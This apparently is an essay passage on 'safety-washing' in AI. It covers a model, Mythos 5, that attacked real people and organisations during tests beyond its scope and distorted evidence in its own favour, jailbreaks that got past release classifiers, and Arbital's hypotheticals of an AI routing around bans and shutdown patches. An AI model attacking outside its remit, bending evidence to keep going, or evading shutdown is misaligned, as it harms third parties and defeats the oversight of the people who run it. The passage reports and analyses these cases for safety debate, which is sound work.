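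In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave the models it was testing internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models and counted 19 such actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

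Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies gave similar but less pronounced results.

Some observers instead blame how the models were tested and monitored. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one outside partner had built all four tests in Anthropic's assessment, and treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for testing. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure across several companies' incidents was a lack of monitoring. Both points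 help explain why the models could do damage and why nobody stopped them, but not why models with the same access behaved so differently.

System safety can accommodate both kinds of cause because it does not look for a single one. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves, then examines the model's behaviour as a further contributing cause. The incidents are harder to reconcile with Kroll and colleagues' rejection of questions of risk "from AI". Their main reason is that risk arises when components interact in a particular system, which was true here. But one of those components, the model, kept attacking after repeated signs that its targets were real, and better containment would not have changed that tendency.

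The incidents also support the critics' argument about testing. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious, because they had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved by permitted means. Like New York's bias audits, these checks covered only the cases someone had thought to include.

Anthropic's explanation of how Mythos 5 came to behave this way includes the company's own decisions. It trained two versions of the model, one with and one without impossible tasks in which the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazier, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

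In a later experiment, Anthropic scored how far models distorted evidence in their own favor, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a version trained with more practice of this kind averaged 2.8. These are a company's figures about its own product, and METR, an outside research group, has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. If the figures hold up, training can reduce a fault in the model itself. But Anthropic released Mythos 5 with more of that fault than necessary, because it chose the version its staff preferred to work with.

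## Do safety measures license the release of riskier models?

Safeguards can weaken the objection that criminals could misuse a powerful model, and so lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. This is the legitimacy argument about police face recognition, applied to safety instead of bias. In Britain, nobody could show that the spread of face recognition depended on a fix for bias. The link is much clearer for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 after saying that models of its class needed new safeguards first. Whether the release was a mistake depends on how much danger remained despite the safeguards.

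Making a face recognition system less biased leaves the surveillance in place, whereas a safeguard against hacking addresses the danger people objected to. If the safeguard works, releasing the model may be reasonable. The critique of debiasing therefore applies to safety measures only where they work less well than people believe or distract from dangers they do not cover.

### "Safe frontier model"

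Roel Dobbe, the critic of the International AI Safety Report, made an early version of this charge about the AI Safety Summit, where world leaders and technology companies met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The summit focused especially on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which might have dangerous abilities. In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Dobbe wrote that the discussion looked increasingly like safety-washing (presenting something as safer than it is), and that a "safe frontier model" is an oxymoron.

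Dobbe's main reason was the curse of flexibility, which gets worse when companies build products on a frontier model they cannot inspect. In Dobbe's view, training with human feedback adds only a "safety veneer".

Dobbe opposed certifying or licensing such models, because a certificate would leave the flaw in place and help companies keep their products secret. The article compares OpenAI to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose salmonella-contaminated peanuts killed nine people despite a certification system. When tests came back positive, the company's chief executive had staff repeat them until one was negative. Dobbe expected AI companies to find similar ways of passing their tests.

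Dobbe makes two claims that are hard to reconcile: that models cause harm only through their interaction with people and other systems, and that frontier models are unsafe by design. If safety is a property of the whole system, a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. Dobbe could more consistently say that nobody can certify a general-purpose model for every use, which would still allow people to judge a particular release. Dobbe also wrote that the inherent risks of complex models have nothing to do with their capabilities. This was hard to defend by 2026, when Anthropic restricted a model because it was so good at hacking.

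### The release of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or provide critical software. The company hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public release on 9 June came less than three months after the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

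Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions that day, according to its launch announcement. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had the new safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, for selected organisations, had some of them switched off.

The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor a conversation for signs of misuse. They look for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. If a classifier detects one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so they also catch harmless requests. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

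Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful answers. They found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. SC Media reported that other outside testers found a handful of successful jailbreaks, one after five days. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

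A critic can say that Anthropic considered the product dangerous and that the safeguards let it sell the product within months. Anthropic comes close to agreeing in its announcement, where it writes that the priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A defender can reply that this is what safeguards are for. Anthropic identified a danger, held the model back, built a defence against the danger, invited outsiders to attack that defence, and accepted that it would annoy some customers.

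A hypothetical example shows how the two readings differ. Suppose a model would enable 100 serious cyberattacks a year without safeguards, and the safeguards prevent 98 of them. If attackers could not have carried out the other two with existing tools, the release adds two attacks a year, even though the safeguards work very well. If they could have used a rival's model instead, the release may add none. It may even reduce the total if defenders use the model to fix flaws.

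The defender compares releasing the model with releasing the same model without safeguards, while the critic compares it with no release at all. The critic's comparison is the right one for deciding whether to release a model, but it is much harder to make because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the release, and tests of safeguards only partly answer that question.

Fable's classifiers also deal mainly with misuse by people. In the launch announcement, Anthropic rated the model's own misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. By September it had disclosed that Mythos 5, the same underlying model, had broken into real systems during tests. The classifiers also check the model's output, so they might stop some attacks it starts on its own. But they cover only a few subjects, and a model can be reckless in others. Passing the misuse tests therefore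 gave little evidence of how safely the model would behave on its own.

### Withdrawal and return

Despite the safeguards, the US government applied export controls to both new models on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the models and could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the government's action as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

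The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards. They had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same, but it still trained another classifier. This classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

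Although the government disagreed with Anthropic, it too seems to have treated safeguards as a condition of release, since it acted after hearing that they could be bypassed and relented after a repair. But other things mattered too. On 26 June, before Fable returned, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, which has fewer safeguards, presumably because it trusted those users. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

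Dobbe would probably see the new classifier as one more patch on a system that nobody fully understands. That criticism is partly right, since the classifier targets a single technique and users will find others. But the comparison with the peanut company fails, because Anthropic changed the product instead of retesting the same one until it passed. Dobbe's complaint about secrecy is stronger. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

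### When a safety score measures ability

Anthropic's safeguards had a specific purpose, and testers could try to defeat them. Companies also report scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and some of these scores rise simply because a model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this is. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The title is their term for presenting gains in ability as progress in safety.

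They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They put these in a table B with one row per model, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they extracted the first principal component, PC₁, the weighting of the tests that captures the most variation between models (here 70.8%). Each model's capability score is its weighted total:

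capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by safety, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability is hard to tell apart from a capability test. They called any correlation below 0.40 low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

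| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by people | −0.31 |
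| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −0.86 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with model ability. MT-Bench was one of these benchmarks, which counts against the idea that training on human preferences is purely safety work. Alignment researchers themselves have argued over whether RLHF research sped up the commercial use of language models.

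Calibration shows most clearly how a safety score can mislead. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the answer was right, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Suppose one model's stated confidence is always 50% and it is right half the time, while another's is always 90% and it is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09.

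The difference arises because the score is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c),

where p is the stated confidence and c is how often the model is right at that confidence. The first term measures calibration and is zero for both models. The second shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had one of 0.20. A company could therefore train a more accurate model and truthfully report a better "calibration" score when calibration had not improved.

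Growth in ability raised models' TruthfulQA scores and also gave them more knowledge useful for attacks. A company that published only the TruthfulQA result would make a riskier model look safer without lying, which is a statistical version of the legitimacy argument.

Most bias benchmarks came out well because more capable models did not automatically score better on them. One exception was a set of BBQ questions in which the facts are clear, where scores had a 0.77 correlation with capability. BBQ's designers included these questions for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind reported them as a safety metric.

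A safety property can be valuable even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues would answer that ordinary progress will bring that improvement anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that remain or get worse as models grow. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good either, as they acknowledge, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

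Their figures describe the models of 2024, and later work suggests that such correlations do not last. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a measure of misalignment in an original set of 21 models, but 0.07 in 19 newer ones. Models of similar ability from different companies also had different safety scores, so a company's choices seem to matter. In its jailbreak test, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

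Safety benchmarks that share a label may not measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same ability usually ranked models in a similar order, while tests that shared the label "refusal" or "bias" often did not. The tests may disagree because safety has many parts, not because they are bad. But the disagreement gives a company more scores to choose from, much as a lender can choose which age groups to compare.

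*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also supports the worry that risk grows with ability, citing preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Agents also sometimes recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway, as Mythos 5 did.

This criticism mostly does not apply to Fable's release, because Anthropic relied on attempts to defeat the safeguards rather than on general scores. In 2024, resistance to jailbreaks was one of the properties that did not improve automatically as models became more capable.

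### The charge against Anthropic

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety made a related charge against the company as a whole in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories hold that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but races to build it first, and that it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

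By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed the statement (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026), including safety researchers, AI ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, *'Not a safe AI company'*, 2026). The signatories argue that a reputation for safety helps the company itself win acceptance, which brings in the money to build more powerful models. The share sale raised more than $81 billion. But the statement offers no evidence that investors bought shares because of the company's safety branding, and they may simply have expected the company to make money.

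The charge about weakened pledges has a firmer basis. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause that applied whatever its rivals did. A defender can argue that a company pausing alone would fall behind and do little to reduce overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* replied that looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

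A commitment to pause matters because outsiders can then expect a company to stop if its safeguards are not ready, instead of having to trust its judgement at the time. Anthropic did hold back the general release of Mythos Preview two months after the change, which counts against the idea that it had stopped caring whether its safeguards were ready. But selected partners used the model, and Anthropic went on to finish a successor, so the episode does not refute the charge that it is racing.

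Other companies have loosened their pledges too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses from 2024 to 2026. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement. The signatories single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company, not because they consider its rivals safe.

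Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended the company in October by saying that it had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control, as Constantin reported in *"I take responsibility"* (2026). Fewer than three months passed between the April announcement and Fable's release, so he was presumably counting from an earlier date.

After the statement appeared, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend on how developers train, test and guard their models, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the essay also disclosed a delay in training. The delay suggests that Anthropic sometimes acts on its warnings, but outsiders cannot rely on a delay they learn about afterwards.

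Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement and is not satisfied with this kind of answer. Writing as So8res in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he does not claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if one can do so more safely than others. But he thinks a company that takes on this task must do everything in its power to change the circumstances that force the choice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. That seems a fair description of the dispute, since Amodei mostly compares Anthropic with a less careful developer, while its critics compare it with what they think the danger requires.

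### Would Anthropic have released Fable anyway?

The legitimacy argument also requires that the release depended on the safeguards. The evidence for this is better than it is for the British police. Anthropic stated its condition for release in April, before the safeguards existed. In June it gave the guarded version to everyone and a less guarded version of the same model to a few. If the safeguards had not affected its decision, Anthropic would have had little reason to build a version that annoyed its customers.

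But the April condition set no numerical threshold. It required safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, and Anthropic decided when it had them. Anthropic went ahead with the release although the UK testers had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and nobody outside the company can tell what result would have stopped it. With a large market waiting, it might have declared whatever safeguards it had by the summer good enough. In that case, the safeguards would have changed the product but not affected whether Anthropic released it.

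Anthropic's internal records could distinguish these possibilities. If the company set the June date before testing the safeguards and kept it regardless of the results, the release probably did not depend on them. If it postponed the launch after a failed test and went ahead only once the safeguards were fixed, they probably were decisive. Anthropic's published reports cannot settle this, since Amodei has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

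For future models, a developer could publish a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an organised argument from evidence that a particular way of releasing a system is safe enough. The developer would have to state in it, before testing, which results would block the release, such as outside testers finding a universal jailbreak within 200 hours, and would have to let those testers publish their findings. The strongest evidence would then be a developer withholding a finished model that failed such a test while a rival sold one just as capable.

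## Did alignment researchers make these criticisms themselves?

Alignment researchers made versions of most of these criticisms themselves. In 2015, before the research on debiasing word vectors, they warned that patching a badly behaved AI may only move the problem elsewhere. Later, some argued that safety research was speeding up the AI they feared, and others that companies were passing off ordinary products as safe. But they mostly worried about AI that could kill or disempower everyone, and said much less about which groups today's systems harm or who decides what counts as harm.

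### Banning one bad plan at a time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem in 2015. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the alignment website Arbital, introduces the problem with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin because that would make them happier. The programmers notice in time and deduct 100 points from any plan in which the AI administers heroin, so it plans to use cocaine instead. When they ban the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. After they ban all drugging by machines, it considers paying people to administer the drugs.

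In symbols, the AI ranks its plans by a score U₁ and chooses the best one, X₁. The programmers dislike X₁ and write a penalty P₁, so the AI now uses

U₂ = U₁ − P₁.

Its next choice, X₂, is likely to be whatever most resembles X₁ without triggering P₁. Some invented scores show why.

| Plan | Original score | After a ban on heroin | After a ban on cocaine too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | 95 | −5 | −5 |
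| Give people cocaine | 93 | 93 | −7 |
| Invent a new drug | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Tell jokes | 10 | 10 | 10 |

After two bans, the AI is still not telling jokes. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the banned behaviour probably scored highly on the AI's own goal, and whatever made it score highly usually makes similar plans score highly too. But if the AI has not yet thought of inventing a drug, it will go back to telling jokes after the second ban, and the programmers will believe they have succeeded.

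The argument depends on three conditions. The AI must search for whatever best achieves its goal, it must have more options than anyone can list, and the programmers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer who bans the centre square can check every other square. Chess has too many positions to check, but it fails the third condition because its rules define checkmate exactly, so a good chess program does not need a growing list of forbidden moves.

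Arbital's *Patch resistance* argues that patches also fail because an AI can achieve almost any goal better if nobody switches it off. If the programmers penalise it for deleting its shutdown function, it could write a second function that restarts it after a shutdown. If they penalise that, it could build a separate program to carry on its work. A safety measure that programmers patched until it worked will therefore probably break once the AI is much more capable. Commercial pressure to get a product running today makes such patching more likely. Dobbe later made much the same complaint about RLHF, drawing on system safety engineering.

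Gonen and Goldberg's result only partly parallels Yudkowsky's warning. They too found that a fix had dealt with the symptom its inventors measured and left much of the problem in place. But the remaining associations were in the word vectors from the start, and anyone with the right test could find them. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI looks for a way around the fix, and there may be nothing to find until it thinks of a new plan. That makes his warning harder to test, and more serious if it is right.

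Arbital also applies the idea to people. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to the closest legal alternative. An employer would be doing this if it gave a résumé filter's score slightly less weight just to escape New York's audit requirement.

In a comment on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the basic point but drew a different lesson. He thought nobody sensible would build an AI to maximise a written goal minus a list of exceptions, because the design was obviously hopeless. Chatbot developers have mostly trained models on human judgements instead. This addresses only part of the worry, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) still pushes a model towards a high score, and Yudkowsky doubted that people could label enough examples to cover everything they care about.

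The evidence from chatbots is also ambiguous. When a model refuses to give a napalm recipe but supplies it inside a story, the user, not the model, has searched for the nearest unblocked request. Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to what Yudkowsky described, because it interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue its attack, but nobody has shown that a ban on some other behaviour led it to do this.

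### Did RLHF make chatbots sellable?

Christiano was also central to the dispute over whether safety work speeds up deployment. He had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI from 2017. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), posted on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. He had wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could study its failures and move on to harder problems.

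One objection to RLHF was that it makes AI more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous AI closer. Christiano replied that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He also thought that holding back useful techniques might only delay progress and make it more abrupt later. He compared holding them back to opposing a simpler tax code in the hope that painful paperwork will turn the public against taxes.

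Another objection, similar to the legitimacy argument, was that RLHF covers up problems and creates a false sense of security. On this view, developers would have to find deeper solutions if models kept behaving badly in obvious ways. Christiano considered this "unreasonably optimistic", because developers would use some other superficial fix instead. His view gets some support from the fact that British police kept using face recognition they knew was biased. He added that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the original problems, and that RLHF itself produces realistic examples of models misleading the people who rate them.

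In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed strongly. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He thought the biggest problem with previous chatbots was that they said controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control over this. If he is right, a technique that alignment researchers developed to improve models' behavior also removed a main obstacle to selling them. Habryka, a member of the alignment community, was making the same kind of charge that fairness scholars had made about face recognition.

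Christiano thought that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a convenient chat program that anyone could use, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. RLHF's importance to that success therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI could have done as well by training on examples of good conversations instead. Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison, because the company used only supervised training on highly rated answers for the earlier model and RLHF for the later one. Christiano saw a modest difference between them, while another commenter had found the earlier model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better.

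Habryka soon cited Microsoft's chatbot Sydney as further evidence, since it behaved so badly after its release that he called it "economically unviable". One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But Microsoft may also have trained it carelessly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. One participant suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only slightly but does much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. If so, both men could be partly right, because RLHF would have added little to what ChatGPT could do but a good deal to OpenAI's willingness to release it.

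Habryka and Christiano also tried to estimate how much ChatGPT had sped up AI development. Habryka guessed that it had led to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, or 2% to 5% of what he took to be the 2023 total. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and estimated that the money would speed up AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the money to go to companies that aim directly at very powerful AI, and expected Google and Microsoft to start racing each other. Both knew they were guessing. Christiano also guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

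A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argued in his defence, his work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", which applies to the bad effects as well as the good. He also conceded that most of the follow-up research, for which he had wanted RLHF early, did not work well until models were much larger, so researchers could have waited. He found this the most convincing argument against the value of his work. It weakens his case more than any of the figures do, because he started the work mainly to get to the harder problems.

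### No technique is safe on its own

The alignment argument most like Selbst and colleagues' appeared on the same forums in 2024. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* denies that any technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on the people who receive it. For example, an AI that obeys its user can help that user write code for a dangerous AI. Tools that reveal how a model works help developers build the next one faster, and a truthful model will also give truthful answers to people with bad intentions.

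Companies also use almost every advance in alignment to release products sooner, since customers want an AI that does what they ask. But the essay welcomes the early release of GPT-4, which showed the public what was coming, and accepts that slower progress could be more dangerous if unused computing power built up in the meantime. It gives no rule for telling helpful research from harmful research, so researchers have to work out for themselves who will use their ideas and how.

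The essay's advice to look beyond the technology resembles that of Selbst and colleagues. But the essay advises technical staff to predict what powerful people will do with their work, and it focuses on the survival of humanity as a whole. Selbst and colleagues wanted designers to learn from the particular people a system affects, who may disagree about what is fair, whereas a researcher could follow the essay's advice conscientiously without speaking to any of those people.

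A writer who uses the name Remmelt made a harsher argument in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), which advised safety researchers not to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.) Remmelt argued that safety methods cannot keep up with models that become more complex and more connected to the outside world, and that the same methods help companies make better products. Remmelt also argued that competition gradually changes what a company asks of its staff, and that a visible safety team helps the company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

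The philosopher Derek Shiller asked whether these companies would be better with no safety staff at all. Remmelt answered that it depends on the work. Other industries make a machine safe by first specifying its uses, users and operating conditions, and Remmelt thought anyone narrowing an AI product in that way would be doing real good. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues later proposed much the same. Remmelt doubted that the companies' leaders would allow such narrowing, since they want to sell one system for every purpose. Remmelt preferred that they not hire people for safety jobs that are close to "ceremonial".

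Shiller thought even a ceremonial job might be worth taking, because someone inside the company can see what it is doing, influence colleagues over lunch, leave a written record of warnings and speak out if it becomes reckless. Remmelt accepted the last point, provided that employees do speak out, and soon. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argued that if a concerned person turns down a job, the company will hire someone less concerned, and the safety-washing will continue "just marginally less effectively".

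That reasoning is weaker for an organisation that sends many people to the same companies than for one person deciding about one job. Remmelt mainly criticised one such organisation, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, whose job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some in product development and IT support. Remmelt argued that if it publicly stopped listing them, a whole community would learn that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that working at a leading company, even in a job unrelated to safety, could be the best step for some readers. His colleague Conor Barnes removed one of the listings and restored missing links to the organisation's article on the benefits and risks of working at a leading AI company.

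### The word "safetywashing"

In July 2022 Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" on LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing. One of his examples of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly reserve in California and many millions on advertising it. His AI example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every piece of software in the world, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl expected more such claims as money and talent flowed into alignment, and thought people would notice them more easily if they had a name.

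He did not think every case involved deceit. Hotels that ask guests to reuse towels probably do help the environment slightly, and some of the managers may sincerely want to. A commenter described acting sincerely when they gave up a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, with only a vague idea of how the work would make AI safer. Their situation is similar to that of the engineer who honestly reports a misleading bias score.

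The word "safetywashing" may be older than Scholl's post. A commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018 while working in AI ethics, mostly on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. Scholl replied that he had searched for it before writing and found little. One person's memory doesn't establish the word's origin, and two groups could easily have coined it independently from "greenwashing". By 2024, Ren and colleagues were using it more narrowly to mean presenting gains in AI capability as gains in safety.

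The same discussion led to a proposed remedy, the X-Risk Sheet. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The sheet is a questionnaire for researchers to attach to any paper they claim reduces this risk. In it, they explain how the work reduces the risk and whether it also makes AI more capable. In 2020, Blodgett and colleagues had made a similar demand of bias research after finding that many papers never explained what harm they were about.

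One critic of the sheets recalled that most undergraduates filled in the safety questionnaires for their psychology experiments just before the deadline, after doing what they wanted anyway. The critic had spent two years on forecasting questions about AI and no longer believed that work mattered for alignment, yet the sample sheet included a case for the safety value of very similar research. The critic thought researchers could tell a similar story about almost any paper, so the form might encourage safetywashing.

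A colleague of Dan Hendrycks, who designed the sheets, replied that researchers were already telling such stories to funders in private, and that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to dispute. The colleague wanted sheets only from researchers who claim to work on safety or want money for it. The argument seems right, but the sheets help only if someone reads the answers critically. New York required outside auditors, but the reports were still incomplete and the city barely checked them.

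### Is a polite chatbot a safer one?

In January 2023 Lizka Vaintrob, who had not seen Scholl's post when drafting, published a similar warning on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that aims to do the most good it can. According to Vaintrob, a company might choose whatever approach to safety suits it, create a safety team without power, or dismiss worries about AI as crazy. It might also use "safety" to mean that its AI is unbiased and not hateful. People could then work for or invest in a harmful company by mistake, and companies could have less reason to do anything more expensive.

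A commenter objected to counting work on bias as "safety-washing". Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, the commenter argued, but nobody knows the correct way to make AI safe, so people could use the term to attack anyone who prefers a different approach. The commenter also regarded unbiased AI as part of safety, and argued that a researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy and works on faulty medical software instead is making AI safer.

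Vaintrob partly agreed, and replied that someone may legitimately reduce sexist output either as practice for controlling more dangerous systems or because sexism matters in itself. The problem arises when a company finds preventing extinction too hard, works on sexism because it knows how, and lets the public think it has dealt with both. Vaintrob suggested the term "existential safety" to distinguish the two problems, and the commenter liked the idea.

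The reverse can also happen. A company that blocks instructions for biological weapons and then advertises its model as "safe" may mislead a speaker of African-American English into thinking the model will rate their job application fairly. In both cases the word is misleading because it is unqualified, and developers can fix this by naming the harm they mean.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for the broad meaning, defining the field as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and representational harm. They object to researchers and organisations that reserve the term for catastrophes, because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and which experts governments invite. Their definition also explains what unites work as different as philosophy about power-seeking machines and software that detects unusual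 inputs.

But their definition would include debiasing and leave out much of the critique of debiasing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place many questions about power and legitimacy outside AI safety because these are not naturally questions about reducing harm. On their account, safety research mostly assumes that an outcome is harmful and that the harm can be measured, so work that challenges either assumption often falls outside the field. Blodgett and colleagues challenged the first assumption, and much of the argument over bias scores is about the second. A safety institute could therefore hire many specialists in bias measurement without making anyone responsible for asking whether a police force should have the system.

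Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering, where a safe system is usually one that poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. By that standard, systemic injustice, human extinction through runaway AI and milder harms to emotional wellbeing are all recent additions to the meaning of "safe". Neither fairness scholars nor alignment researchers can then accuse the other group of taking over a word that was originally theirs. Fearnley and Habli take no side on which meaning is best, and they acknowledge that their baseline is itself a choice, since safety engineers have other definitions.

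They see advantages in the wider meaning of safety, such as pressure on developers to state which harms a safety case covers, but they also link it to conflict between groups of researchers. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had widened safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

The mistrust went far enough that an unfinished 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum listed AI ethicists, along with companies, politicians and others, among the groups that oppose AI safety. The essay accuses that year's AI summit in Paris of safety-washing because the summit's statement reduced safety to a paragraph about trust and the reliability of information. It recommends preparing policies for the aftermath of an AI disaster, when governments might suddenly want them, rather than trying to win through a broad coalition.

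### Who defines harm, and whether to build at all

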